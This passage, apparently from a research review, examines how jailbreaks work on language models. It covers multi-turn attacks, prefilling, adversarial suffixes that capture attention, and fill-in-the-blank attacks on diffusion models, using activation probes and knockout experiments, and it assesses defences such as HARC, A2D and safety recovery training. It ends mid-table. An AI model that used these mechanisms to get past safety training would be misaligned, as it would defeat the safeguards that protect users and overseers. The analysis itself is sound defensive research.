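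None of this refutes the organisation hypothesis, because a sequence can help on requests where a good first message fails. Whether it does seems to depend on the model. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B, a single-turn attack called AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 71.1% of requests from one benchmark, compared with 64.2% for Crescendo. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 3.8%, Crescendo on 10.7%, and another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, on 40.9%. A conversation may help most against models that resist single messages well, but this is only a guess because the tests covered just three target models.

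### Extra turns as extra attempts

Every additional turn gives an attacker another chance to succeed, which makes many comparisons between short and long attacks hard to interpret. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports a success rate of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and erosion of the model's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would produce at least one success 88% of the time. Real attempts on the same request aren't independent, so steering may well have contributed, but the two percentages aren't enough to show that it did.

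*MultiBreak* (2026) reduces this problem by counting one attempt for each method. It compares conversations with single adversarial prompts for the same harmful goals, and finds that conversations succeed more often and that their success rate grows with the number of turns. But the single prompts came from a different program, so they are worded differently from the conversations. A longer conversation also gives the attacker more replies to work with.

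Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the budget. They ran five multi-turn attacks with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, and then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. In a further comparison, they also required three judges to agree on every success. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Attack | Original budget and judge | Equal budget, original judge | Equal budget, three judges |
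|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

With the original settings, Crescendo came fourth of the five. With equal budgets and stricter judging, it came first on GPT-4o and on two Llama models, while X-Teaming led on GPT-5 with 25.2% against 18.3%. ActorBreaker's success rate on GPT-4o fell by more than half when the attack could no longer start over. Crescendo did slightly better with the smaller budget, presumably by chance, so gaps of about 5 points between two runs may mean little.

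When the researchers then replaced parts of Crescendo with the corresponding parts of other attacks, the method of writing messages mattered most. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under equal conditions, base each message on the model's last reply, while the other three use messages planned in advance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adapting to the replies may explain the difference. Varied plans seem less important, since repeated runs of Crescendo, which always follows the same general strategy, eventually did about as well as runs of X-Teaming that each used a new one.

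*SoK* has similar evidence from three versions of X-Teaming with the same number of turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, the version with a single fixed plan succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 82% for the version in which a language model revised the plan in response to the conversation. That version also had several plans to choose from, so the gain doesn't come from adaptation alone.

Adaptation is a third explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks, alongside accumulation and organisation. The attacker learns from each reply what the model will accept and uses this to choose the next message, so the final order is partly a record of that search. Researchers could test whether order has an effect of its own by resending the messages from a successful conversation to the same model, once in the original order and once shuffled, without letting the attacker adapt. Feng and colleagues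 replayed successful conversations unchanged, but on other models, where they worked 41% to 67% of the time. Most of those conversations had originally succeeded with their first message, so the replays provide almost no evidence about sequences.

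## Interventions on the model's internal activity

The experiments described so far change the text that a model receives and record its answer. Their results often have several possible explanations, because a model can give the same answer whether it fails to detect the harm in a request or detects it and complies anyway. Researchers who have a model's weights can also read the numbers it computes for each token and change them while it is running.

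### Probes, directions and causal tests

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for each token. Write h for the list at one token in one layer. A *probe* is a simple classifier that takes h as its input. To build one for harmfulness, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record h at a fixed place such as the last token of the prompt, and choose weights w and a constant b so that

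1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the harmful prompts and close to 0 for the harmless ones. If the probe also works on new prompts, the model's activity contains information that separates the two groups. The model may make no use of that information. A probe could probably tell whether a request for a soup recipe used British or American spelling, even if the recipe came out the same. The probe may also have picked up something that tends to accompany harm, such as violent vocabulary.

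A *direction* is the difference between two averages, such as the average h for harmful prompts minus the average h for harmless ones. The *projection* of a new prompt's activity measures how far that activity points along the direction, and this measure has the same weakness as a probe. But researchers can also add the direction to h, or remove it, while the model runs. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing a single direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

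*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another. *Attention knockout* stops one group of tokens from drawing on another group. These interventions can show that some part of the model's activity affects the answer, which probes and projections can't show on their own. They need careful controls, though, because almost any large disturbance changes what a model writes.

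### Causal tests of prefilling

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, used all of these methods to study prefilling. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a three-word affirmative opening cut refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 3%. A probe at the last token of the prompt gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests the model answered under the attack, compared with 0.966 for the harmful requests it refused without the attack and 0.055 for harmless requests.

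Kwon points out that the prefilled words could not have weakened the harm signal at the prompt, because they come after it and leave the activity there unchanged. The measurement does show that the signal was strong to begin with, which rules out the explanation that the model complied because it failed to detect the harm. The signal also retained some influence. With a weaker prefilled opening, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. In a random pair of one refused request and one complied with, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

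Kwon then tried to restore refusals during the attack. Replacing the activity at the start of the answer with the average activity from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did replacing it with activity from harmless prompts. The result therefore doesn't show that the harm signal causes refusal. Any such replacement seems to break the continuation, after which the model falls back on refusing.

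Adding only the harm direction had a smaller effect, raising refusals to 48%, compared with an average of 14% for a control of 24 random directions of the same size. Results for the random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, so at least one produced more refusals than the harm direction. The model refused 12% of harmless requests.

Kwon tested where adding the harm direction matters by varying its position within a stretch of 22 tokens, comprising the prefilled opening and the 18 tokens the model wrote next. Adding it to the first half restored refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it to the whole stretch (41%). Adding it to the second half restored refusal in only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it to a single token at the start of the answer restored refusal in 9%. The harm direction therefore matters most in the early part of the answer, which spans more than one token.

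The "first half" includes the attacker's own words, which are essential to the effect. When Kwon added the direction only to tokens that the model had written, refusals stayed at 3% or below. The figure for the second half may also be low because the test ended too soon to record refusals caused by adding the direction to the last 11 tokens. The answers seem to have ended after 18 tokens, and Kim and colleagues found that most refusals of unfinished prompts appear only after the model has completed a sentence.

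Another intervention worked better. Kwon took the average difference between the model's activity while refusing and while complying, and added it to the activity at the first tokens the model wrote. This restored refusal for 74% of new requests, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size. However, activity recorded during a refusal also reflects the words of the refusal, so the intervention may have done little more than push the model towards writing an apology.

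### The base-model control

These results do not show how a few prefilled words keep influencing the answer. The words might suppress a safety mechanism, or the model might continue them as it would any other text. Kwon used attention knockout to distinguish these two explanations. The knockout multiplies selected attention weights by 1 − λ before the model normalises the weights to add up to one, so λ = 1 removes the selected weights and λ = 0.5 halves them. Kwon stopped the first nine tokens the model generated from attending to the prefilled words. The control removed the same total attention to other tokens in the prompt.

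| Model and measure | No knockout | Attention to prefill removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained 1.5B, refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Safety-trained 1.5B, harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Base 1.5B, harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Base 7B, harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

Although the base models had no learned refusal for the prefilled words to suppress, they depended on those words about as much as the safety-trained model did. Kwon concludes that a prefilling attack works mainly through the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. Safety training mainly affects what happens once the prefilled words have less influence. When the knockout made the compliant continuation less likely, the safety-trained model moved about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal tokens as the base model did.

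This is a sensible reading, and the base-model control is the best part of the study, but much remains unexplained. When Kwon removed attention to the prefilled words throughout the answer, harmful content on the safety-trained model fell to 3%, but refusals reached only 29%. At least two thirds of the answers therefore contained neither a recognised refusal nor recognised harmful instructions, and some may have been incoherent. The knockout also can't affect the first token the model writes, because the model predicts it from the last prefilled word, so the experiment can't show how compliance starts, only how it continues.

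Kwon worked alone, mostly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and ran the full set of causal tests on only two of them. The attack also worked on larger models, cutting refusals from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on a Phi-3 model with 14 billion parameters. But on the safety-trained 7B model, the knockout reduced harmful content without clearly restoring refusals. Kwon counted refusals by phrase matching, but a check by hand suggests this did not inflate the main result, since 45 of 48 answers without a refusal phrase were harmful.

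### Separate signals for harmfulness and refusal

Kwon's probe reads the last token of the prompt. In a chat, that token is usually part of the template, which marks the end of the user's message and the start of the model's turn. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity at the template tokens mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse, while activity at the last token of the request reflects whether the request is harmful.

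Removing the template tokens after the request reduced the refusal rate for harmful AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% on Qwen2 7B. The models may have refused less often partly because the format was unfamiliar, so this doesn't prove that refusal forms at those tokens.

For better evidence, the researchers looked at requests where harmfulness and refusal come apart. They computed the average activity for harmful requests that a model refused (μ₁) and for harmless requests that it answered (μ₂), then scored other requests by

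s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂),

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way. A positive score means that a request is closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly scored positive, and harmless requests that it refused mostly scored negative. At the last template token, the pattern was the other way round. The score thus follows harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second.

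Zhao and colleagues found support for the same distinction by intervening on the model's activity. They extracted a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, each from its own position. Adding either to a harmless request could make a model refuse it. They then asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The result for the refusal direction alone would be ambiguous, because "No" is a kind of refusal. But the harmfulness direction can make a model refuse in one task and say "Certainly" in the other, so it can't just be making negative words more likely.

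If Zhao and colleagues are right, Kwon's harm probe may partly measure an upcoming refusal. Kwon has some evidence against this. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, had an average harm score of only 0.225, even though the model refused 59% of them. The probe is less reliable on unfamiliar wording. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful AdvBench requests but 0.49 for unsafe requests from another collection.

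Prefilling can't change the harm signal or the refusal signal at the template tokens, because both come before the prefilled words. A model under this attack may therefore detect the harm and come close to refusing, but still continue the opening that the attacker supplied.

### Attacks that suppress different signals

Attacks that change the prompt can alter both signals. Zhao and colleagues examined three kinds of such attack, using prompts that had succeeded against each model. They used the average score s at the last token of the request as a harm detector. The table gives the share of these prompts that the detector still classified as harmful.

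| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial strings (GCG) | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

Adversarial strings left the harm signal readable in nearly every case, so they must work mainly by means other than removing it. The refusal signal was indeed low. Persuasive rewording often removed the harm signal as well. Templates removed it on Qwen2 but not on the Llama models, so the same type of attack can affect models differently.

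*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences on Llama-3.1-8B. It measured projections for three attacks: DAN, which gives the model a persona; PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. At the end of the prompt, DAN suppressed only the refusal signal, and PAIR only the harm signal. CodeAttack suppressed both, so the projections for its prompts were much like those for harmless ones.

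These measurements involved no intervention, so they can't show that suppressing a signal made an attack succeed. Chua and colleagues write that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt, but they also report that PAIR activates it, which counts directly against such a claim. On Qwen-2.5-7B, both DAN and PAIR succeeded even though they left both signals at moderate to high values, so a strong refusal signal before the answer evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

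The researchers also measured the signals while the models were answering. They averaged activity over the first 32 tokens of an answer and computed new directions from harmful answers, harmless answers and refusals. For DAN and PAIR, the harm signal was about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. For CodeAttack, it was weaker but still stronger than in harmless answers. These results agree with the finding in *Any-Depth Alignment* that harm remains detectable in the middle of an answer, and extend it to disguised requests whose harm registered only once the model was answering.

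### Training the two signals together

Chua and colleagues reasoned that if harmfulness and refusal always rose together, an attacker could no longer suppress one and leave the other. Their training method, HARC, measures the harm projection p₁ at the last token of the request and the refusal projection p₂ at the last template token. For harmful requests it minimises

max(0, m − p₁) + max(0, m − p₂),

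where m is a target level, so training pushes each projection up until it reaches m. For harmless requests it minimises max(0, p₁) + max(0, p₂), which pushes both down to zero or below. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

The two directions became more similar in the trained layers, although the formula adds two separate penalties and so does not directly make refusal depend on harm. After HARC, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary training on the same examples lowered the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, and made the models refuse many more harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the Llama model refused 3.5% after HARC, 23.9%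 after ordinary training and 10.9% with neither.

Most of the remaining successes came from CodeAttack, whose success rate on Llama fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues say that its prompts produce activations that barely align with either direction, so the training has almost nothing to amplify. That doesn't follow from their formula, because if p is the cosine between h and a direction, the gradient of p with respect to h has size √(1 − p²)/‖h‖, which is largest when p = 0. More likely, the training requests included few or none in this form, so the method rarely had a chance to correct them.

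Versions of HARC trained only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced attack success about as much as the full method, which also weakens the case for its design, although these versions refused more harmless requests. The four attacks all work through the prompt, so the results don't show whether HARC would stop prefilling. In the paper's tests, someone with access to the weights could undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

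### Adversarial strings and attention

The probe results suggest that adversarial strings act on refusal more than on the detection of harm. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* used attention knockout and patching on GCG strings at the end of a prompt, and found that the strings act mainly through the template tokens just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. A successful string captures an unusually large part of the attention at those tokens, and strings that work on many different requests capture the most. Suppressing this capture weakened the attack, which is evidence that it is a cause of the string's success. But the study covers only GCG, and most of its experiments used a single small model, Gemma 2 2B.

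*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* connects the captured attention to refusal. An *attention sink* is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content explains. Punctuation marks and the marker at the start of a text are often sinks. Tokens in adversarial strings tend to become sinks too, and their effects add up across layers to weaken the refusal signal. Increasing the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and reducing it lowered success by up to 84%. These are the largest relative changes observed, so they show that the mechanism matters in some cases but not its average effect.

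Strings at the start of a prompt fit this account less well. Eddoubi and colleagues examined successful attacks on five models and measured, in every layer, the average attention from the tokens of a compliant answer to the string and to the request. When the string was at the end, it received more attention than the request in the later layers. When it was at the start, the request received more attention in most layers, and the string stood out only in some early layers. A string can therefore succeed without dominating attention in the layers that earlier work had focused on.

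One possible reason is that a string at the start acts indirectly, by changing how the model processes the request. The measurement would count that as attention to the request. Knockout could test this by blocking attention from the request to a string at the start, while leaving all other attention intact. Eddoubi and colleagues only measured attention. They also didn't compare the string with harmless text in the same positions, so their results can't show how much of the difference comes from the string and how much from its distance from the answer.

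### What each attack can change

The position of an attacker's text limits which signals it can affect. A string after the request can change the activity at the template tokens but not at the request itself. A string, story or conversation before the request can change both, as can rewriting the request.

Kwon argues that adversarial strings weaken the harm signal in the prompt, whereas Zhao and colleagues found it largely intact. The position at which the signal is read may explain this apparent disagreement. Kwon's probe reads the last token of the prompt, which a string added at the end can affect. The same string would not change the activity at the last word of the original request. Kwon also argues from other work that the signal weakens, rather than measuring it.

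The harm signal always survives prefilling and usually survives an adversarial suffix. It often survives a persona or a jailbreak template, depending on the model. Persuasion and repeated rewriting can weaken or reverse it, and code can hide it almost completely until the model begins to answer. No single internal mechanism could explain all of these results, because prefilling succeeds when both signals before the answer are fully intact and CodeAttack succeeds when both are nearly absent.

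Much less is known about reordered requests. Chua and colleagues group *FlipAttack* with CodeAttack as an attack that encodes its instructions, but they did not measure the signals for *FlipAttack*. If reversing words also hid the harm signal in the prompt, that would support the view that models fail to detect the harm in time. If the signal stayed strong, the model would have detected the harm but failed to refuse. A low score would still need checking, because a probe trained on ordinary sentences might score scrambled text low even when the model has understood the request.

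## Comparison with models that do not write from left to right

When an attacker prefills an answer, the model skips the point where it usually refuses, and it also has compliant text to continue. In an autoregressive model, it is hard to tell which of these matters more, because the opening of the answer is also the first thing the model writes. Diffusion language models can write the end of an answer before the beginning. Comparing the two kinds of model can help show whether a weakness comes from writing left to right or from relying on text that is already there.

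### How masked diffusion works

The diffusion models in these safety studies learn by filling in blanks. A training program takes a text, picks a share λ between 0 and 1 at random, and replaces each token with a blank with probability λ. The model sees the words on both sides of each blank and predicts the missing tokens. Training minimises

−(1/λ) × Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ | the partly blank text),

where the sum covers the blanks and q is the probability that the model gives to the correct token xᵢ. Dividing by λ stops texts with many blanks from counting more than texts with few.

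To answer a question, the model starts from a row of blanks. In this invented example, someone asks where the cat sleeps, and the answer has six tokens.

| Step | Answer so far | Tokens fixed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | □ □ □ □ □ □ | none |
| 1 | □ cat sleeps □ □ □ | "cat", "sleeps" |
| 2 | The cat sleeps □ the □ | "The", "the" |
| 3 | The cat sleeps by the stove | "by", "stove" |

At every step, the model computes probabilities for all the blanks at once. The program fixes the tokens with the highest probabilities and leaves the rest blank, and the model then recomputes the probabilities using the new words. An autoregressive model would need six steps, always starting with "The". Diffusion can be faster, but tokens fixed in the same step are chosen without regard to each other. If the two likely endings were "by the stove" and "in the garden", the third step could produce "in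 the stove".

The program can also use other rules, such as fixing tokens in random order, from left to right, or from right to left. A fixed token normally does not change. Users can fix some words, such as the headings of a form, before the model starts, and the model then fills in the blanks to fit them.

### Text fixed in advance

An attacker has more options against these models than prefilling offers, because the supplied text can go anywhere in the answer, including after a blank. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called DIJA, which surrounds blanks with fixed text and leaves the harmful request in plain words. The table gives success rates on JailbreakBench, as judged by Llama 3. The zero-shot baseline doesn't adapt the request to the model, while PAIR keeps rewriting it.

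| Model | Zero-shot | PAIR | DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 0% | 29% | 81% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 1% | 39% | 82% |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| MMaDA-MixCoT | 33% | 42% | 81% |

Three of the four models almost never complied with the zero-shot requests, so they had learned to refuse. Fixed text got past those refusals. On another benchmark, HarmBench, DIJA succeeded in 47% to 61% of cases. DIJA wasn't always far ahead of older attacks. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, succeeded in 80% and 76% of cases on the two LLaDA models, though only 11.5% on Dream.

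Wen and colleagues blame two properties of diffusion models: they make each blank fit the text on both sides, and they fill many blanks in parallel. They think the parallel filling leaves the model no chance to detect a harmful answer and stop, as an autoregressive model could. This second explanation is doubtful, since autoregressive models also often fail to stop after a prefilled opening.

A test by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, also suggests that the order of writing matters little. They ran DIJA on the same models with five rules for choosing which tokens to fix. On LLaDA, the attack succeeded in 81.3% of cases when the model wrote from left to right, 79.4% from right to left and 76.9% in random order. On Dream, the rates ranged from 80.6% to 87.5%. Each rate comes from 160 requests, so chance could explain most of these differences. The test is better evidence than a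 comparison between two models, because the model's weights stay the same. But it doesn't test Wen and colleagues' first property, since a diffusion model that writes from left to right can still see fixed text further on.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured a success rate of only 8% for DIJA on LLaDA-8B-Instruct with JailbreakBench, against the 81% above. Misjudged answers don't account for the gap, because two human raters who read the same answers counted 14% and 12%. The gap may be due to where the attack's text was placed. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a prompt followed by an entirely blank answer, and 95% of the safe answers followed the usual pattern of a refusal. If the prepared text was part of the user's message, the model was free to write the whole answer itself. The gap would then show how much the attack depends on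 having its text in the answer.

The number of blanks can also affect refusal. A diffusion model typically starts with a set number of blanks, so it has information about the length of its answer before it starts writing. Wen and colleagues show LLaDA-1.5 refusing a sensitive question when the answer is short and giving potentially harmful content when it is long. Jeung and colleagues found that the PAIR attack succeeded less often on this model when answers were shorter. A short answer may leave too little room for harmful detail, or the model may have learned that short answers are often refusals.

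### Safety by step and by position

An autoregressive model writes its answer from the start, so the tokens it writes early are also the ones near the beginning. To separate writing order from position, Jeung and colleagues measured the divergence between safety-trained and base versions of LLaDA at each step of writing, using 150 harmful requests with harmful answers from the base model. The divergence was high in the first steps, then fell quickly, whether the program fixed tokens from left to right, by confidence or at random. In random order, the first tokens written can be anywhere in the answer, so the pattern doesn't depend on the opening words alone.

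They conclude that alignment in diffusion models is shallow in time. But the divergence would also fall for a simpler reason. Late in the process, most of the harmful answer is already in place, so both models can predict the few missing tokens from their neighbours.

Before LLaDA and Dream wrote anything, Wang and colleagues fixed a short phrase of agreement at one of five places in a 128-token answer. The phrase therefore always came first in time, and only its position varied. In a second test, they did the same with a phrase of refusal in the base models' answers. The table shows how often a guard model classified the answers as unsafe.

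| Model and phrase | No phrase | At the start | An eighth in | A quarter in | Halfway | Three quarters in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct, agreement | 1.3% | 93.9% | 71.9% | 51.1% | 38.3% | 29.7% |
| Dream-Instruct, agreement | 1.9% | 74.1% | 31.6% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA-Base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 16.6% | 35.1% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| Dream-Base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 24.6% | 35.8% | 48.6% | 60.4% |

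Position matters even for models that don't have to write from left to right. This is evidence against the idea that the opening of an answer is special only because the model writes it first. Replies in the training data usually show at the start whether they will help or refuse, and a diffusion model can learn this pattern as well as an autoregressive one can.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that phrases that appear early in generation affect safety wherever they are in the answer. That holds for LLaDA, but on Dream a phrase of agreement in the second half of the answer raised the rate only from 1.9% to 5.1%. Later positions also leave less room for harmful text after the phrase, so a fairer test of position would keep the number of blanks after it constant. In one of the paper's examples, the model filled the space before the phrase with a refusal and then wrote harmful instructions after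 it.

To study timing, the researchers let the model write normally until a chosen step. If "sorry" or "can't" was then the most likely token at some blank, they fixed it there. Doing this in the first few steps made answers safer, but the benefit had mostly disappeared by step 8 in the base models and by steps 16 to 32 in the safety-trained ones. They take this as a sign that early steps have the most influence. But the method changed nothing when neither word was the most likely token at any blank, and that probably happened more often at later steps, so the benefit could have shrunk partly because there were fewer interventions.

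They also tracked how refusal words rose and fell in the model's predictions for the first 16 positions. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, a refusal word was the most likely token at some point, but the program fixed one in place in only 4.1% of them, compared with 98% of safe answers. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps in safe answers and 7 in unsafe ones. This resembles the prefilling results on autoregressive models, where a sign of harm is present inside the model but doesn't decide the answer.

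Wang and colleagues then changed the writing rule so that the program fixes a refusal word in place early if the signal persists for three steps. With DIJA prompts on HarmBench, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 40.5% to 34.0% on LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.75% on Dream. Accuracy on mathematics and news classification fell by at most half a point. The gain on LLaDA is modest, perhaps because the rule can only strengthen a refusal signal that is already present.

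### Training a refusal at every position

Jeung and colleagues' training method, A2D, teaches a model to stop wherever harmful text appears. The researchers took harmful answers, blanked out random tokens, and trained the model to put the token that marks the end of a text in every blank. Because the share of blanks varied from almost none to all of them, the model practised stopping at every stage of an answer. It also trained on safe answers, where it had to restore the original words. (The paper gives the size of the training set as 30,000 examples in one place and 3,021 in another.)

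The table shows success rates on HarmBench before and after A2D. The average covers DIJA, prefilling, PAIR, ReNeLLM and the zero-shot baseline.

| Model | DIJA before | DIJA after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 82.9% | 1.3% | 60.2% | 6.8% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 82.7% | 3.5% | 58.4% | 9.1% |
| Dream | 84.4% | 0.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% |

After ordinary training on refusals, the DIJA attack still succeeded against LLaDA 79.6% of the time. The A2D defence also remained effective when the attacker supplied a whole harmful answer with one sentence missing. It was less effective against disguised requests, where the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded in 9% to 22% of cases. This makes sense if the model has to recognise harm in the surrounding text before it can stop.

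Ordinary performance suffered little. On LLaDA, the average score fell from 66.6 to 66.2 on general knowledge and reasoning and from 41.4 to 40.6 on mathematics, but rose from 32.6 to 35.0 on coding. The largest fall on any model was 2.1 points, in mathematics on LLaDA-1.5. None of the three models refused any of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which only sound dangerous.

LLaDA answered 55.7% of 70 longer prompts of this kind before A2D and 47.1% after, while LLaDA-1.5 went from 45.7% to 54.3%. Each change amounts to six prompts, so the test is too small to show whether A2D makes the models refuse long harmless prompts more often.

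The program can also detect harmful requests from the probability of the end token. If it stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.9 at the first blank in the first step, LLaDA-1.5 rejects harmful requests about six times faster and wrongly refuses 1.6% of the XSTest prompts.

A2D's training signal can also be used with autoregressive models. In a preliminary trial, the researchers taught two such models to predict the end token after a harmful passage. This cut the success rate of prefilling from 47.5% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 46.3% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR's success rate fell from 42.5% to 29.4% on Llama and hardly changed on Qwen. The trial didn't measure ordinary performance, but its results suggest that neither left-to-right writing nor diffusion forces a model to continue harmful text, and that the choice of training examples matters more.

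### Attacks made for autoregressive models

Attacks on prompts transfer unevenly to diffusion models. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, report that AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreak prompts, succeeded on 0.8% to 12.5% of HarmBench requests when they applied it directly to four diffusion models. PAIR reached more than 40% on the LLaDA models but 1.5% on Dream. (Most of the HarmBench figures for older attacks are identical to those of Wen and colleagues, so they are probably not a second measurement.)

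Harmful answers transferred much better than the prompts that produced them. Gan and colleagues used AutoDAN on an autoregressive Mistral model, then gave the diffusion models fragments of its answers to complete. This raised the success rate on HarmBench to between 61.3% and 76.5%. Supplying fragments succeeded more often than the direct attack in all 48 combinations of attack, source model, target model and benchmark.

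This fits the other evidence that diffusion models readily complete text that someone else has begun. It is weaker evidence of practical danger, because the attacker must first get a harmful answer from another model. The finished text also contains words from that answer, so the judge partly scores material that the diffusion model didn't write. The researchers removed openly harmful words from the fragments, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

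The low success rates of direct attacks don't show that writing in a different order protects a model. Some of these rates may not be stable across studies. Against Dream, the ReNeLLM attack succeeded on 11.5% of JailbreakBench requests in the study by Wen and colleagues but on 74% in the study by Gan and colleagues, which used a different judge.

### Models that differ in more than their order

The two kinds of model also differ in size, training data and safety training, so comparisons between them do not isolate the effect of writing order. Wen and colleagues note that LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream's developers started from the weights of an autoregressive model. MMaDA's high zero-shot rate suggests that it had less safety training than the others. All four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

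Dream and Qwen2.5-7B are the closest available pair to compare, because Dream's starting weights came from the Qwen2.5 family. Jeung and colleagues tested both models before applying A2D.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| PAIR | 11.9% | 11.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 47.5% | 41.5% |
| Prefilling | 47.5% | 64.0% |

Dream and its autoregressive relative did about equally well against attacks on the prompt. One such attack, PAIR, succeeded on LLaDA in 77.5% of cases, so on this attack the two diffusion models differed far more from each other than Dream did from its autoregressive relative. Prefilling worked more often on Dream than on that relative, which might be because Dream is more likely to fit its output to supplied text, but the two models were also trained differently after their shared starting point.

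Changing the writing order within one model avoids this problem, but a model writing in an unfamiliar order can look safe because it has stopped producing useful answers. When Dream wrote from right to left, the PAIR and ReNeLLM attacks almost never succeeded, and Jeung and colleagues found that the model was mostly producing end tokens. A cleaner experiment would train two models of the same size on the same text and safety examples, one to write from left to right and the other to fill in blanks, and check that both answer harmless questions equally well before attacking them.

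## Trials of methods that change how a model refuses

A2D's small trial on Qwen and Llama suggests that left-to-right models can learn to stop partway through a harmful answer. Other researchers have tried to do this by retraining the model on different examples or by checking its answer as it writes. Because the first tokens matter most, another approach has the model use them to decide whether to help.

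### Training on answers that turn into refusals

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried the most direct remedy. Ordinary training data never shows a refusal after a harmful answer has begun, so they made examples that do. Each *safety recovery example* consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then immediately a refusal r, often mid-sentence. If the rule forbade revealing the endings of novels, the answer in an example might read "The culprit turns out to be the I can't give away the ending."

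The training minimises the average of

α × [−ln p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × [−ln p(y′ | x′)].

The first term makes a refusal more likely after a harmful opening. It doesn't cover the harmful tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write them. In the second term, x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is the original model's answer to it, which keeps the model's behaviour on harmless requests from drifting. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise chose it at random from 1 to 100.

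The researchers used 256 harmful requests to retrain Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. They would have preferred to include the examples in the original safety training, but its data and methods aren't public. The table gives attack success rates before and after the retraining.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
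| Adversarial strings (GCG), AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial strings (GCG), HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request hidden in computer code | 82.5% | 53.5% |

The method worked best against prefilling, which has the same form as the training examples, and worst against requests hidden in code. General ability changed little. The model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%, and its scores on knowledge and mathematics tests moved by less than a point.

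Refusing partway through an answer also helps against repeated sampling. In the earlier invented example, each token after a compliant opening had a 0.1% chance of turning the answer into a refusal, and 100 attempts had about an 80% chance of producing at least one fully compliant answer. If training raises the per-token chance of refusal to 2%, the chance of at least one fully compliant answer falls to about 3.5%, even though the model opens compliantly as often as before.

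Qi and colleagues also varied the longest harmful opening in the training examples and measured the success of prefilling.

| Longest opening in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 20 | 40 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery training | 42.1% | 56.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
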